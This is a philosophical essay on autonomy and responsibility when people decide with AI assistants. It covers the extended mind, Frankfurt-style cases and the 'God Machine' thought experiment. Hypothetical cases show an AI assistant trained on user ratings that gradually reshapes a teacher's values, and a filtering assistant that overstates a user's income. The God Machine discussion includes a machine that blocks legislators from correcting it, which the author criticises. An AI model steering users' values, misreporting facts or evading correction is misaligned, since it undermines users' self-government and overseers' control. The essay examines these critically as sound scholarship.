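# When a Person and an AI Decide Together: Theories of Autonomy and Whose Decision It Is

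## What it takes for a decision to be a person's own

Personal autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), an autonomous person lives by reasons and motives that she takes as her own and that do not come from manipulation or other distorting outside forces. Philosophers developed this idea with individual humans in mind, and they often use brainwashing and addiction as examples of losing autonomy.

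Machines now contribute to many human decisions. Some people with Parkinson's disease have brain stimulators that adjust their own output, drivers follow a navigation app's directions, and office workers let an AI assistant draft, rank and recommend. A hybrid agent is a person together with an AI component that does part of the thinking behind the person's decisions. The philosophical question is when a hybrid agent's decisions still belong to the person, and whether the person keeps control as the AI component does more of the thinking.

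### The stages of a decision

In a hypothetical case, Nadia is looking for a flat in a city she does not know well, and she uses an AI assistant with access to her mail, calendar and bank account. The assistant searches four hundred listings and shows her eight. It lists the rent, commute time and street noise for each, and recommends one. Nadia reads the comparison, visits two of the flats and chooses the recommended one. The assistant fills in and sends the application, then pays the deposit. A week later it compares the lease with the advertisement and flags a service charge that the landlord had not advertised.

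A decision has five stages: options come up, someone weighs the reasons for and against them, an intention forms, someone acts on it, and someone checks the result. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, use three stages, which are intention formation, sensitivity to reasons and execution. They argue that an AI device can affect any of these, and that which one it affects matters for how one should judge its user. Raising options and checking results should be separate stages because AI assistants do so much of their work there.

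The AI component affects Nadia's decision differently at each stage. If it omits a flat, she can't disagree with the omission as she could with a recommendation, because she never sees the flat. When it weighs the reasons for her, a comparison that lists noise but leaves out damp will bias her judgement even if every statement in it is true. A well-timed prompt to apply before the weekend influences her intention directly. In the execution stage, the assistant may pay a deposit that she did not mean to pay. If the result goes unchecked, she carries the error into her next decision.

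How much work the AI does is therefore a poor guide to whose decision it is. The AI may spend the most hours, filling in forms, and still leave the choice entirely to Nadia, while one line of code that filters the listings could settle it.

### Extenders and collaborators

Some AI components work as part of their user's own thinking, while others work alongside the user as a separate party. In *AI Extenders* (2019), Hernández-Orallo and Vold proposed terms for this difference. They define a cognitive extender as an external thing, physical or virtual, that couples with a person to enable or improve their thinking, and whose removal leaves them thinking no better than before they had it, or worse. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that runs on AI. The definition excludes attention-sharpening drugs and learned rules of thumb because they work inside the head. It also excludes a job that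 someone hands over whole and collects when it is finished.

The phrase "more than all" covers atrophy. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and follows it without question as long as things go well. She is very competent with the app but could hardly find her way without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver picks the best route on 60 trips in 100 before she has the app and on 90 with it. If the app fails after a year and she drops back to 60, she has lost what it gave her. If she drops to 40, she has lost more than that, because her own skill has atrophied. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* raises the related possibility that AI enables people to behave as if their natural intelligence had grown when it has stayed the same.

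Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish four relations between a person (A) and a device (E), using translation as their example. The table adds a collective case to that example and applies all four relations to Nadia's search.

| Relation | Notation | Translating a text | Finding a flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | A[E] | The user works through the text with the program, leaves it the easy passages and corrects its mistakes | Nadia weighs the flats herself, using the program's comparison as she goes |
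| Collective | A + E | A human translator and a separate system divide the chapters between them | Nadia visits flats while a system with its own assignment negotiates with landlords |
| Replacement | A ← E | The program translates the whole text alone | The program picks a flat and takes it |
| Internalisation | A with E as a subscript | The user picks up the program's better turns of phrase and can do without it | Nadia learns which streets are noisy and searches unaided |

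Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that a person who translates with a program and knows a little of both languages can do much better than either could alone, because she learns where the program fails. They add that this counts as extension, rather than collaboration, only if the program lacks autonomy.

Engineers use "autonomy" in a second sense, calling a delivery robot autonomous when it completes its task without help. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, separates three levels of autonomy. Operational autonomy covers reacting to circumstances, strategic autonomy covers comparing plans and outcomes, and moral autonomy belongs to beings who recognise one another's claims and answer for what they do. In Richter's view, machines reach only the first two levels. An assistant that spends two days negotiating with landlords is autonomous in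 the engineer's sense, which is enough to make it a poor fit for A[E], whether or not it governs itself as a person does.

Nadia's assistant falls under different headings at different stages. While she reads its comparison and argues with it, the pair come close to A[E]. When it files the application unattended, it replaces her for that stage. The classification matters because it determines whether the assistant's weighing of reasons counts as Nadia's own. That weighing is already part of how she thinks if she and the assistant form one extended agent, but if they are two parties, it is advice that becomes hers only when she adopts it.

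### Part of the mind, or a cause acting on it

The idea of an extended agent comes from a dispute about where the mind ends. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) started with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 100, plus about 200 to select the button, and players do this partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers compared this with a future player whose brain implant rotates the shape as fast as the computer does. If rotation by the implant counts as thinking, they argued, it is hard to see why rotation by the button should not, since the only difference is whether it happens inside or outside the skull.

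Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument from processes to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, they concluded that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and that the belief lay partly outside his body. Four features make this a clear case of belief: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he accepts what he finds automatically, and he consciously accepted it earlier. They were unsure whether the fourth is necessary.

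An AI assistant differs from the notebook in the fourth feature. Otto wrote the address down himself, but Nadia has never seen the recommendation that her assistant generates on Tuesday morning, so she cannot have already accepted it. The third feature, automatic acceptance, causes a different problem. It would help make the assistant part of her mind, but it would also let a bad recommendation through.

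Critics hold that cognition is embedded in its surroundings but does not extend into them. On this view, Otto depends on his notebook, but it influences his thinking from outside. They add that notebooks and biological memories work quite differently. Hernández-Orallo and Vold favour extension but concede a further weakness in the argument from parity, which matters more for AI than it did for notebooks. When a tool gives a person an ability that no brain has, nothing inside the head can be compared with it.

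Whether a device can be part of a person's mind remains disputed, but the answer affects whose decision it is less than one might expect. Telakivi and colleagues observe that one can often describe a device's role either way, and that what makes up a thinking process is a separate question from what makes up an agent. They also cite the philosophers Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who hold that the problems of responsibility, autonomy and manipulation stay the same under either description. Addiction supports this view, since an addict's craving is inside his head, yet he may still fight and disown it. Whether the device is part of the person matters more for what counts as harming them. If the assistant is part of Nadia, a stranger who tampers with it may wrong her much as he would by interfering with her body, as Clark and Chalmers foresaw.

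### Four accounts of autonomy

Some influences on a decision undermine a person's self-government, while others are just part of the background against which she decides. Every theory of autonomy tries to distinguish the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), and philosophers have not agreed on how to do it. Four families of theory matter most for hybrid agents.

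The **hierarchical endorsement account** goes back to a 1971 paper by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Its test is whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. This is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about one's own desires, but not all second-order desires are of this kind. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined two addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, and when he takes the drug, a force he does not accept as his own moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would renew it if it faded. He takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. Frankfurt offered this as a theory of free will, and writers on autonomy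 later adopted it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. On this account, it does not matter where the higher-order desire came from or whether it is sensible. Why it should have such authority is a question for cases in which an AI changes what its user wants to want.

**Reasons-responsiveness** theories judge a decision by how the process behind it would behave if the facts were different, rather than by the person's attitudes. A process is responsive when it can recognise reasons for and against an action and would produce another choice if those reasons changed. Someone who would board a train even if she knew the bridge ahead had collapsed is not responding to a strong reason against boarding, even if she fully approves of her wish to travel. John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and Susan Wolf have all defended views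 of this kind. Their views require a response to a wide enough range of reasons, though not to every reason, and much of the argument among them is about how wide that range must be. Fischer and Ravizza use the idea in a theory of responsibility, and the conditions it sets matter most when a machine carries out part of the act.

**Historical accounts** add a condition on how the person came to have her desires and values. Alfred Mele describes a good person whom others have brainwashed into wanting to do something bad. She acts deliberately, on beliefs and desires that now fit together, so it is hard to explain what is wrong by considering only her present state. John Christman proposes that a person must be able to examine, without deceiving herself, the process that formed her desire, and must not be disposed to resist that process once she sees it. Christman and Mele both stress the person's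 own reasoning. If her upbringing took away her ability to question her attitudes, she would be governed by what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls "programmers". She may hold any number of false beliefs and still satisfy these accounts, provided that she can test her motives against everything else she thinks.

The last family is **relational autonomy**. Baumann (2008) notes that philosophers have mostly stopped asking whether autonomy has social conditions and now ask which ones. In the broad sense that Baumann takes from Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, a relational theory treats people as socially embedded, with identities that form within relationships and under the influence of race, class, gender and ethnicity. Some relational theorists think good relations are a cause of autonomy, as good teaching is a cause of literacy. Others think that standing in certain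 relations is part of what autonomy is. A common view among relational theorists is that contempt or domination can strip someone of the self-respect and self-trust she needs to have a point of view of her own, so the test is whether her relations to others leave her with both. In his encyclopedia notes on autonomy, Christman also cites Joel Anderson's work on "scaffolding", which counts technology and the built environment, along with personal relations, among the supports for autonomous living.

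Nadia's choice of flat looks different under each of these tests. She chose it because she wants a short journey to work, and when she thinks about that desire, she is content to act on it. On the hierarchical account, that is enough to make the decision hers.

On a reasons-responsiveness theory, whether the choice is her own depends on the whole process, including the part she does not see. If the street had been louder, the comparison would have shown it and she would have picked another flat. But she would have made the same choice if a better flat had appeared on a website that the assistant does not search. Her choice therefore responds to reasons about the eight flats in the comparison, but not to many reasons about the rest. Anyone looking for a flat misses some relevant reasons, so the verdict depends on how responsive a choice must be to count as her own, though a filter that systematically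 hid the cheaper listings would be hard to excuse.

Suppose that in the spring Nadia cared little about travel time. For months the assistant put travel time at the top of every comparison because users rated those comparisons highly, and she came to care about it a great deal. If she learned how this happened and did not mind, her decision would pass Christman's historical test. If she felt that someone had steered her, it would fail, even though every present fact about her would be the same.

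A relational theorist would look at how the arrangement has affected Nadia's standing. She might treat the assistant like a well-informed friend, argue with it, and ask her sister for a second opinion. Or she might stand in a sunny kitchen and no longer trust that she likes it until the assistant confirms it. She could choose the same flat for the same reasons in either case.

### Responsibility, the feeling of control and the power to do otherwise

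A person is morally responsible for an act when she is a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Responsibility often accompanies autonomy, but a person can have either without the other. She may govern herself and do something wrong for which she is not to blame. Nadia, for example, might rent from a landlord who evicted the last tenant illegally, and have no means of finding out. Conversely, suppose the assistant overstates Nadia's income in the application, and she sends the form unread even though she knows the assistant tends to round figures up. The false figure hardly expresses a decision of hers, but the landlord may still blame her for not checking.

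Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect the division of blame to become a practical problem, because the developer's share of responsibility may shrink if people see the tool as merely extending the user. In 1971, Frankfurt described two people who, unaware of each other, flick two switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. He held that each is fully responsible for the light, though neither is solely responsible. By the same reasoning, the developer who built in the rounding can be fully to blame without making Nadia any less to blame.

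The feeling of being in control is also distinct from autonomy. Richter discusses patients with Parkinson's disease who said they felt like a robot or an electric doll after surgeons implanted stimulators in their brains. Other users of neural devices regard themselves as active operators. Such testimony is the best evidence of how life with a device feels, but it is weaker evidence of who governs the decisions. Richter warns that patients may understand "autonomy" as independence when the researcher means self-determination, and at least one argument in this literature rests on the words of a single patient. The feeling can also be present when autonomy is missing. Mele's brainwashed woman might not notice anything wrong. Richter would say that she still acts autonomously at the operational and strategic levels and lacks only moral responsibility, but that description leaves out what troubles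 historical theorists most, that someone else instilled the values she acts on.

Finally, autonomy differs from having alternatives. Nadia may be able to afford only one flat, but taking it can still be her own decision. The principle of alternate possibilities ties responsibility to the ability to do otherwise. Frankfurt attacked it with cases, recounted by Greenspan, in which an agent decides for his own reasons but a hidden cause would have produced the same act anyway. In one case, a man who doesn't know he is addicted to a drug takes it because he has decided to. His addiction would have driven him to take it if he hadn't, but it plays no part in his action. Similarly, Nadia's bank might have blocked the deposit on any more expensive flat, but if she never considered one, the block doesn't help explain her choice.

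## A machine that would override a wrong choice: the God Machine

Frankfurt's best-known case against the principle of alternate possibilities comes from his 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not interfere, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide against the act, Black would make him decide for it. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Black is a counterfactual intervener because he would have changed Jones's choice if necessary.

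Cova, in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, sets out the argument in five steps. Applied to Jones, they are:

1. In an ordinary case, without Black, Jones is morally responsible for what he does.
2. Adding Black changes nothing about how Jones decides or acts, because Black never intervenes. It therefore makes no difference to Jones's responsibility.
3. So Jones is responsible when Black is there too.
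4. With Black there, Jones could not have done otherwise.
5. So a person can be responsible for an act without having been able to do otherwise, and the principle is false.

Frankfurt also explained why the principle had seemed obvious. "I couldn't have done otherwise" is often a good excuse, but he thought it excuses people only when the inability explains what they did. He proposed a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Jones does not have this excuse, because he would have done the same thing if Black had not been there.

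Some philosophers reply that Jones still has a small alternative, because he could have begun to decide the other way and forced Black to act. Others object that Black can be sure what Jones will decide only if something has already determined the decision. Anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will then not accept that Jones is responsible.

### What the machine watches and what it blocks

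Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, give Black's role to a computer. In their story, set in 2050, scientists have modified human neurons so that each one sends a signal when it fires and responds to light from outside. A self-learning computer, the God Machine, uses these signals to monitor the thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions of everyone alive. It can alter any of them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

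The machine rarely intervenes. When someone intends to murder an innocent person and is certain to go through with it, the machine acts and the would-be murderer "changes his mind". It leaves minor lies and infidelities alone. People in the story disagree about whether it should also stop adultery and cheating in exams, and the machine itself settles the matter by preventing only acts that would have sent someone to prison, after which the prisons close.

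Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe a slightly different machine. It acts just before or immediately after someone decides to commit murder, torture or rape, and it ignores petty theft and tax evasion. This doesn't quite fit the earlier rule, because courts send people to prison for tax evasion.

The difference in timing matters more, because a machine that waits for a settled intention leaves people free to choose wrongly and stops only the act, while one that intervenes earlier also stops the choice. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (Pugh, 2017) illustrates this with Alex, the violent young man in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. After aversion therapy, Alex feels so sick whenever he starts to form a violent intention that he cannot carry it out. He has lost freedom of action, but he may still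 want to hurt people as much as ever. A treatment that changed his motives so that he never decided on violence would have taken away his freedom of choice.

Savulescu and Persson are known for defending moral enhancement, the use of drugs and other biomedical means to improve people's moral motives. In one of their examples, an Oxford mathematics professor called John walks past a beggar outside his college every day and looks away. After he starts taking a drug that makes him feel other people's suffering more vividly, he gives her an apple rather than money, which he thinks she would spend unwisely. John is acting on reasons he now appreciates better.

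The God Machine takes away people's freedom, and even their ability, to do certain wrongs, but it doesn't strengthen anyone's motivation to do right. Persson and Savulescu concede that it is therefore not moral enhancement. In the 2012 paper they also accept that when the machine replaces a person's intention, it subjects him to an alien will and undermines his autonomy. They argue that preventing murder and rape is worth that loss.

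### Harris's objections and the replies

The machine was partly an answer to the philosopher John Harris. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) took an objection to moral enhancement from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God describes man as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argued that nobody can choose the good without the freedom to fall, and that there is no virtue in doing what one has to do.

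Persson and Savulescu use Frankfurt's argument to reply that a woman who weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing while the machine stays idle deserves the same praise as someone no machine is watching. Harris answers that his concern is liberty rather than praise. Pugh reads Harris as thinking that responsible agents must be able to affect what happens in the world. Under the God Machine, no murder will happen whatever anyone decides, so deciding not to murder has no effect.

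Pugh points out that a person may need control only over whether she is the author of the good act. The God Machine leaves her this control, since either she refrains from the wrong act herself or the machine makes her refrain. This seems enough for the decision to be hers. If Nadia pays her rent on time because she promised to, she has kept her promise, even if the bank would otherwise have taken the money the next morning.

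Harris also worried that people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from plenty of lesser wrongs, and that some mistakes harm their victims too much to be worth the lesson.

Harris then compared life under the machine to being in a locked room without knowing it is locked, and said that a person there is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but they hold that if he decides to stay, he stays freely. They add a variation in which he has no idea whether the door is locked and doesn't bother to try it because he wants to stay anyway. They think it would be peculiar if whether he stayed freely depended on a fact that he freely chose not to find out.

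Harris also accused them of giving up the principle that "ought" implies "can". They reply that they accept the principle, which requires that a person who ought to stay in the room can stay, but not that he can also leave.

In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) responded with examples of people who lose an option they never try to use. A man is proud of his passport and doesn't know that the authorities have cancelled it. A seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case she needs it, but the machine swaps the pills for sugar, and she dies without ever reaching for them. The machine erases Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps. Harris argues that each person has already lost something, whether or not they ever find out. He also cites John Locke, who held that a man who stays voluntarily in a locked room is still not at liberty to go.

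On Locke's description, both sides can be right. Harris's examples show that an idle block can wrong someone by taking away an option, but not that what the person did in the meantime was any less his own. If the man with the cancelled passport spends the summer at home because he likes his garden, staying is his own decision. Persson and Savulescu can accept both points, because they regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and allow it only to prevent something worse.

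The remaining disagreement is about how much the option of doing grave wrong is worth. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2013) compares Harris's view to a traditional defence of belief in God, which holds that God permits evil because the freedom to do evil is so valuable. Persson and Savulescu answer by citing Dostoevsky's character Ivan Karamazov, who tells his brother how two parents tormented their small daughter and asks why anyone should learn about good and evil if it requires such suffering. Few people would think the parents' freedom was worth what the girl endured.

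Harris's other two objections concern power. He compares accepting the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu compare it instead to living under laws, which restrict people without enslaving them. They admit that the machine is more restrictive than laws, since people can break a law and risk punishment, but nobody can do what the machine blocks. Their reply relies on how little the machine interferes. Pugh notes that republican philosophers would reject this reply, because they consider a slave unfree even if his master never interferes.

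Finally, Harris asks how anyone would regulate, challenge or review such a machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly and add or remove borderline acts from the list of what it prevents. Some entries would be permanent, including killing or torturing innocent people who have not consented. If members of the assembly were about to change a permanent entry, the machine would interfere with their decision too. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing to Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

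This last reply is the weakest. If the permanent list contained a mistake, or the machine misread what the members were doing, the machine would stop the only people with the authority to correct it. They wouldn't know it had stopped them, because they would think they had changed their own minds.

### Jillian and the helpful chip

In 2008, Neil Levy attacked the second step of Frankfurt's argument with a case in which a device that never acts seems to affect someone's responsibility. Jillian, a good swimmer with a pathological fear of deep water, sees a child drowning while she is walking on a beach. If she tried to save him, panic would overcome her, although she wrongly believes she could manage. Without telling her, a kind neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain that would calm her fear if she decided to go in. She decides not to, so the chip never activates, and the child drowns.

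Levy holds that Jillian is responsible for the child's death because she could have saved him. Without the chip, she would have been to blame for not trying, but not for the death. The chip, though idle, has therefore given her an ability on which her responsibility depends. Levy argues that if an idle device can give someone such an ability, another may be able to take one away. Frankfurt's defenders therefore can't assume that Jones is as responsible with Black there as he would be without him.

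Cova describes two earlier replies. Haji and McKenna deny that Jillian gains an ability of the relevant kind. Clarke accepts that she does, but denies that an intervener who does nothing can take such an ability from Jones, because Jillian's case involves an omission and Jones's involves an act.

Cova explains that this difference matters because whether someone failed to save a child depends on what would have happened if she had tried. If a device would have helped her, then not trying can count as failing to save the child. What Jones did, however, depends only on what actually happened. Cova also distinguishes abilities from possibilities. Suppose Jillian has no chip but carries a potion that would temporarily suppress her phobia. Until she drinks it, she is not able to rescue the child, but rescuing him is possible for her, and that is enough to make her answerable for his death.

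The same reasoning works in reverse. Cova imagines a Jillian who has no phobia and no wish to help, and a hostile neuroscientist whose chip would have terrified her if she had tried to help. She deserves blame for not trying, but she isn't responsible for the death, since she could not have prevented it. So a device that never activates can still change which omissions a person is responsible for. For hybrid agents, this means that someone whose AI aid would have helped her if she had tried may have lost an excuse.

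Cova's main reply is that Frankfurt's argument doesn't need the disputed step. The five-step version is indirect, because it begins with an ordinary case and applies the same verdict to the case with Black. The direct version uses only the case with Black. Jones is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise, so the principle is false. This argument doesn't depend on whether Black's presence changes Jones's abilities. If Black removes an ability, the case shows that Jones can be responsible without it.

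The direct version requires people to judge Jones responsible without first comparing him to someone in an ordinary case. Cova tested this with a story by Miller and Feltz, in which a device in a security guard's brain would have made him steal a car if he hadn't decided to steal it himself. Cova gave the story to 200 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 179 who agreed that the guard could not have done otherwise. Of these, 163 (91%) held him morally responsible. Among the 97 who said they had not compared the story with an ordinary case, 86 (89%) held him responsible. Most participants explained their answers by writing that the guard had made a choice or acted on his own.

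The survey shows that the judgement is common and comes easily, but not that it is correct. Levy replied that people may reach it because they tacitly assume that a person's mind and abilities stop at the skull, and so conclude that a device can't matter if it does nothing inside it. Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, offer another explanation. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racket, has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve there and then. An idle intervener removes specific abilities, such as Jones's ability to decide otherwise on this occasion, but Jones keeps the capacity to respond to reasons, which is a general ability.

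Levy had already called a similar distinction of Clarke's covertly circular, arguing that it assumes the judgement it is meant to support. Cova and Naar answer that their distinction is not specific to minds. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, although it won't break if dropped. This is a good answer as long as the device, like the packing, leaves the person's own thinking as it was. It is less clear what to say if the device is part of how she thinks.

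### If the block is part of the person

Suppose that Black is a chip and that Jones and the chip form one extended agent. On a reasons-responsiveness theory, this could make Jones less responsible. Jones alone would have chosen differently if the reasons had been different, but Jones and the chip together would have made the same choice whatever the reasons were. Counting the chip as part of Jones makes Levy's worry more serious, because the process that now counts as Jones's own is less sensitive to reasons.

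The God Machine would do less damage in this respect, because it blocks only grave wrongs. A person together with such a device would still respond to reasons about where to live, whom to marry and whether to pay a parking fine, but would be incapable of murder. Many decent people already are. As Savulescu and Persson point out, a virtuous person may be unable to do what she thinks is terribly wrong, and nobody concludes that she is unfree. But her inability comes from what she cares about, while the device would produce the same inability in someone who had no such concerns.

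A block is therefore not an exercise of self-control just because it is part of the person. Jillian's phobia is part of her, but it works against her, as an addict's craving does. Ulysses, by contrast, chose to be restrained by others. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. Savulescu and Persson use his story to argue that someone who connects to the God Machine voluntarily keeps her autonomy, even when it stops her.

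On the hierarchical endorsement account, Ulysses fares well because he wanted not to act on his desire to follow the song. Someone who fears his own temper and asks for a device that will stop him from attacking people is in a similar position. So it matters a great deal who set the rule. Ulysses chose what his crew would prevent, and the restriction ended when the ship had passed the island. In the God Machine story, the machine decides which acts to prevent. A person could still adopt its rule as her own, as people adopt moral rules they didn't invent, but she would need to know what the rule was and be able to refuse it.

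Savulescu and Persson suggest that parents could connect their children to the machine, and that the children could choose to disconnect as adults. They admit that criminals would be unlikely to volunteer, so the machine could eliminate serious crime only if someone connected them by force. The comparison with Ulysses doesn't cover these people, because they wouldn't have chosen the constraint themselves. The argument for connecting them is that society may override a person's autonomy to protect others. That may well be right, but it doesn't make the machine's block a form of self-control.

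Someone who doesn't know the machine exists deliberates exactly as she would without it, which is why Frankfurt kept Jones unaware of the device in his example. Someone who knows may stop deliberating. If a man gives up a plan to kill his rival only because he knows the machine would stop him, he satisfies Frankfurt's narrower principle and deserves no credit for holding back. But someone who has never heard of the machine can't endorse the restriction it imposes. Christman's historical test also depends on how she would react to learning the truth, and she might well be horrified to discover a hidden block in her brain.

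Even people who know that the God Machine exists don't know when it has acted. In the story, they suspect that it intervenes but don't know how often, and the would-be murderer credits his change of heart to a good moral education. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* raises the difficulty that people then seem unable to give themselves or anyone else warranted praise for not committing a terrible act. A person may have refrained entirely on her own, but she can't tell. Ulysses knew he was being restrained because he could feel the ropes. A device that notified its user each time it blocked something would give her the same knowledge, and she could object if the block was a mistake.

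Some of Savulescu and Persson's characters, whom the story calls lovers of freedom, dislike the idea of intervention so much that they take extra moral training and therapy to rid themselves of every wicked intention. The machine limits their options as much as everyone else's, although the story says that they remain completely free. The training makes it more likely that their decisions not to do wrong are their own.

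### What happens when prediction is imperfect

Black and the God Machine never make mistakes, but any real device would. In an illustration with invented numbers, a machine monitors 1,000,000 decisions, of which 100 are gravely wrong. It catches 99% of those and mistakenly blocks 0.1% of the rest.

| | Gravely wrong | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
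| Blocked | 99 | about 1,000 | about 1,099 |
| Let through | 1 | about 998,900 | about 998,901 |

The machine prevents 99 grave wrongs but also blocks about 1,000 harmless decisions. Harmless decisions are so much more common than grave wrongs that only about 9% of its blocks are correct, even though it allows about 99.9% of harmless decisions. For at least half of its blocks to be correct, it could block no more than about one harmless decision in 10,000.

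The share of blocks that are mistaken rises as serious wrongdoing becomes rarer, and in Savulescu and Persson's story moral enhancement has already made it very rare. If only 10 of the million decisions were gravely wrong, the same machine would correctly block about 10 decisions and still wrongly block about 1,000, so about 99% of its interventions would be errors.

In one standard version of Frankfurt's case, the device makes mistakes of this kind. Connie is deciding how to vote, and a neuroscientist's chip will make her vote Republican if she thinks deeply about a certain policy. She can't vote Democrat without doing so, so the chip will prevent every Democratic vote. But she could also think deeply about the policy and still decide to vote Republican. The chip would take over in that case too, even though she would have voted the way the neuroscientist wanted without it. A designer who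 wants to prevent every wrong choice has to act on early signs, and some of the people who show those signs would not have chosen wrongly.

These errors don't refute Frankfurt's argument, which applies to each of the nearly 999,000 decisions, out of a million, in which the machine stays idle. But a real intervener sometimes acts, so its defenders also have to justify the thousand or so wrong blocks. Persson and Savulescu could reply that preventing 99 murders is worth a thousand needless changes of mind, and many would agree if the machine only made a thousand people forget a passing thought. It would be harder to agree if the machine had mistaken a surgeon's decision to operate for an intention to wound, or had stopped a woman from fighting off an attacker.

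## An assistant that changes what its user wants to want

The God Machine replaces a person's intention but leaves their values as they were. An AI assistant that someone consults every day might never block a choice, yet over time it could change what they care about, and then the standards they use to judge what is worth caring about.

In a hypothetical case, Owen teaches music at a secondary school. In January he wants to start a free youth orchestra in his town. He sometimes daydreams about a large online audience, but he considers this vanity and is glad it doesn't drive him. He starts planning his evenings with an AI assistant. Its developer trained it on users' ratings, and users rate conversations about goals with countable results highly. When Owen brings up the orchestra, the assistant gives him a sensible list of tasks. When he mentions a video lesson he once posted, it gives him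 a detailed plan, an estimate of how many people the video could reach and a lot of encouragement. The assistant tells him nothing false, and nobody at the company means to change him.

By June he spends most evenings making paid video lessons, and he wishes he didn't want to. In the autumn he discusses this with the assistant, which suggests that he may have mistaken fear for modesty, and that a project reaching ten thousand people does more good than one reaching thirty. He thinks about this for weeks and comes to agree. By December he wants his channel to grow, is glad he does, and thinks he planned the orchestra because he was timid.

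### Why Owen passes the hierarchical test

The hierarchical test, from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), is whether someone is moved by the desire they want to be moved by. Frankfurt called the wish to be moved by a particular desire a second-order volition.

| | Desire that moves Owen | Desire he wants to be moved by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | To start the orchestra | To start the orchestra | His own |
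| June | To grow the channel | To start the orchestra | Not his own |
| December | To grow the channel | To grow the channel | His own |

In December Owen easily passes Frankfurt's test. He has thought hard about which ambition should guide him, so he is not what Frankfurt called a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of his desires wins. He is even better placed than Frankfurt's willing addict, since he could give up the channel if he wanted to.

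Owen fails the test only in June, when he resembles the unwilling addict. He passes after the autumn conversations, which bring his standards into line with his new ambition. If the assistant had changed only his ambition, he would have stayed at odds with himself and might have done something about it. So on the hierarchical account, Owen has more autonomy when the assistant changes both his ambition and his standards than when it changes only his ambition.

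A defender of the account can reply that people often change in this way. A woman whose friend pushes her to go running may hate it at first, then come to want to go, and then be glad that she wants to. Nobody doubts that her running is her own. But the account covers only how someone's desires fit together now, so it can't distinguish her case from Owen's, even if they differ.

### What makes the endorsing desire his own

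Owen's approval of his ambition is itself a desire. The approval is supposed to make the ambition his own, but then something must make the approval his own. If a third-order desire does this, a fourth-order desire must make that one his own, and so on without end. If nothing makes the approval his own, it is unclear why the approval should have more authority than the ambition.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, pressed this objection. He argued that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict just adds more competing desires. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires too, not caring which of them prevails. Watson proposed that a person's values have the authority that Frankfurt gave to higher-order desires. Values differ from desires because a person can want something without seeing any good in it, as when a squash player who is losing badly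 wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racket. For Watson, a person acts freely when what moves him agrees with his judgement of what is worth doing.

This avoids the regress, but it gives the same results for Owen. In June his motives and his values conflict. In December they agree, because the assistant has influenced both his desires and his judgement of what is worth doing. Watson later accepted that people can also freely do something they don't think is best, because it is fun or thrilling. If so, Owen may have been acting freely even in June, when he enjoyed making videos but disapproved of it.

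Frankfurt answered the regress in three ways over two decades. In 1971 he wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question about them arises. Watson found this arbitrary, since calling a commitment decisive doesn't explain where its authority comes from.

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared this commitment with deciding to stop checking a sum. A person could check his addition forever, but he can reasonably stop once he is confident that another check would give the same result. Similarly, a person who commits to a desire can be wholehearted about it, meaning he has no doubt about which side he is on, even if contrary desires remain. Owen can be wholehearted about the channel and still miss the orchestra on some evenings.

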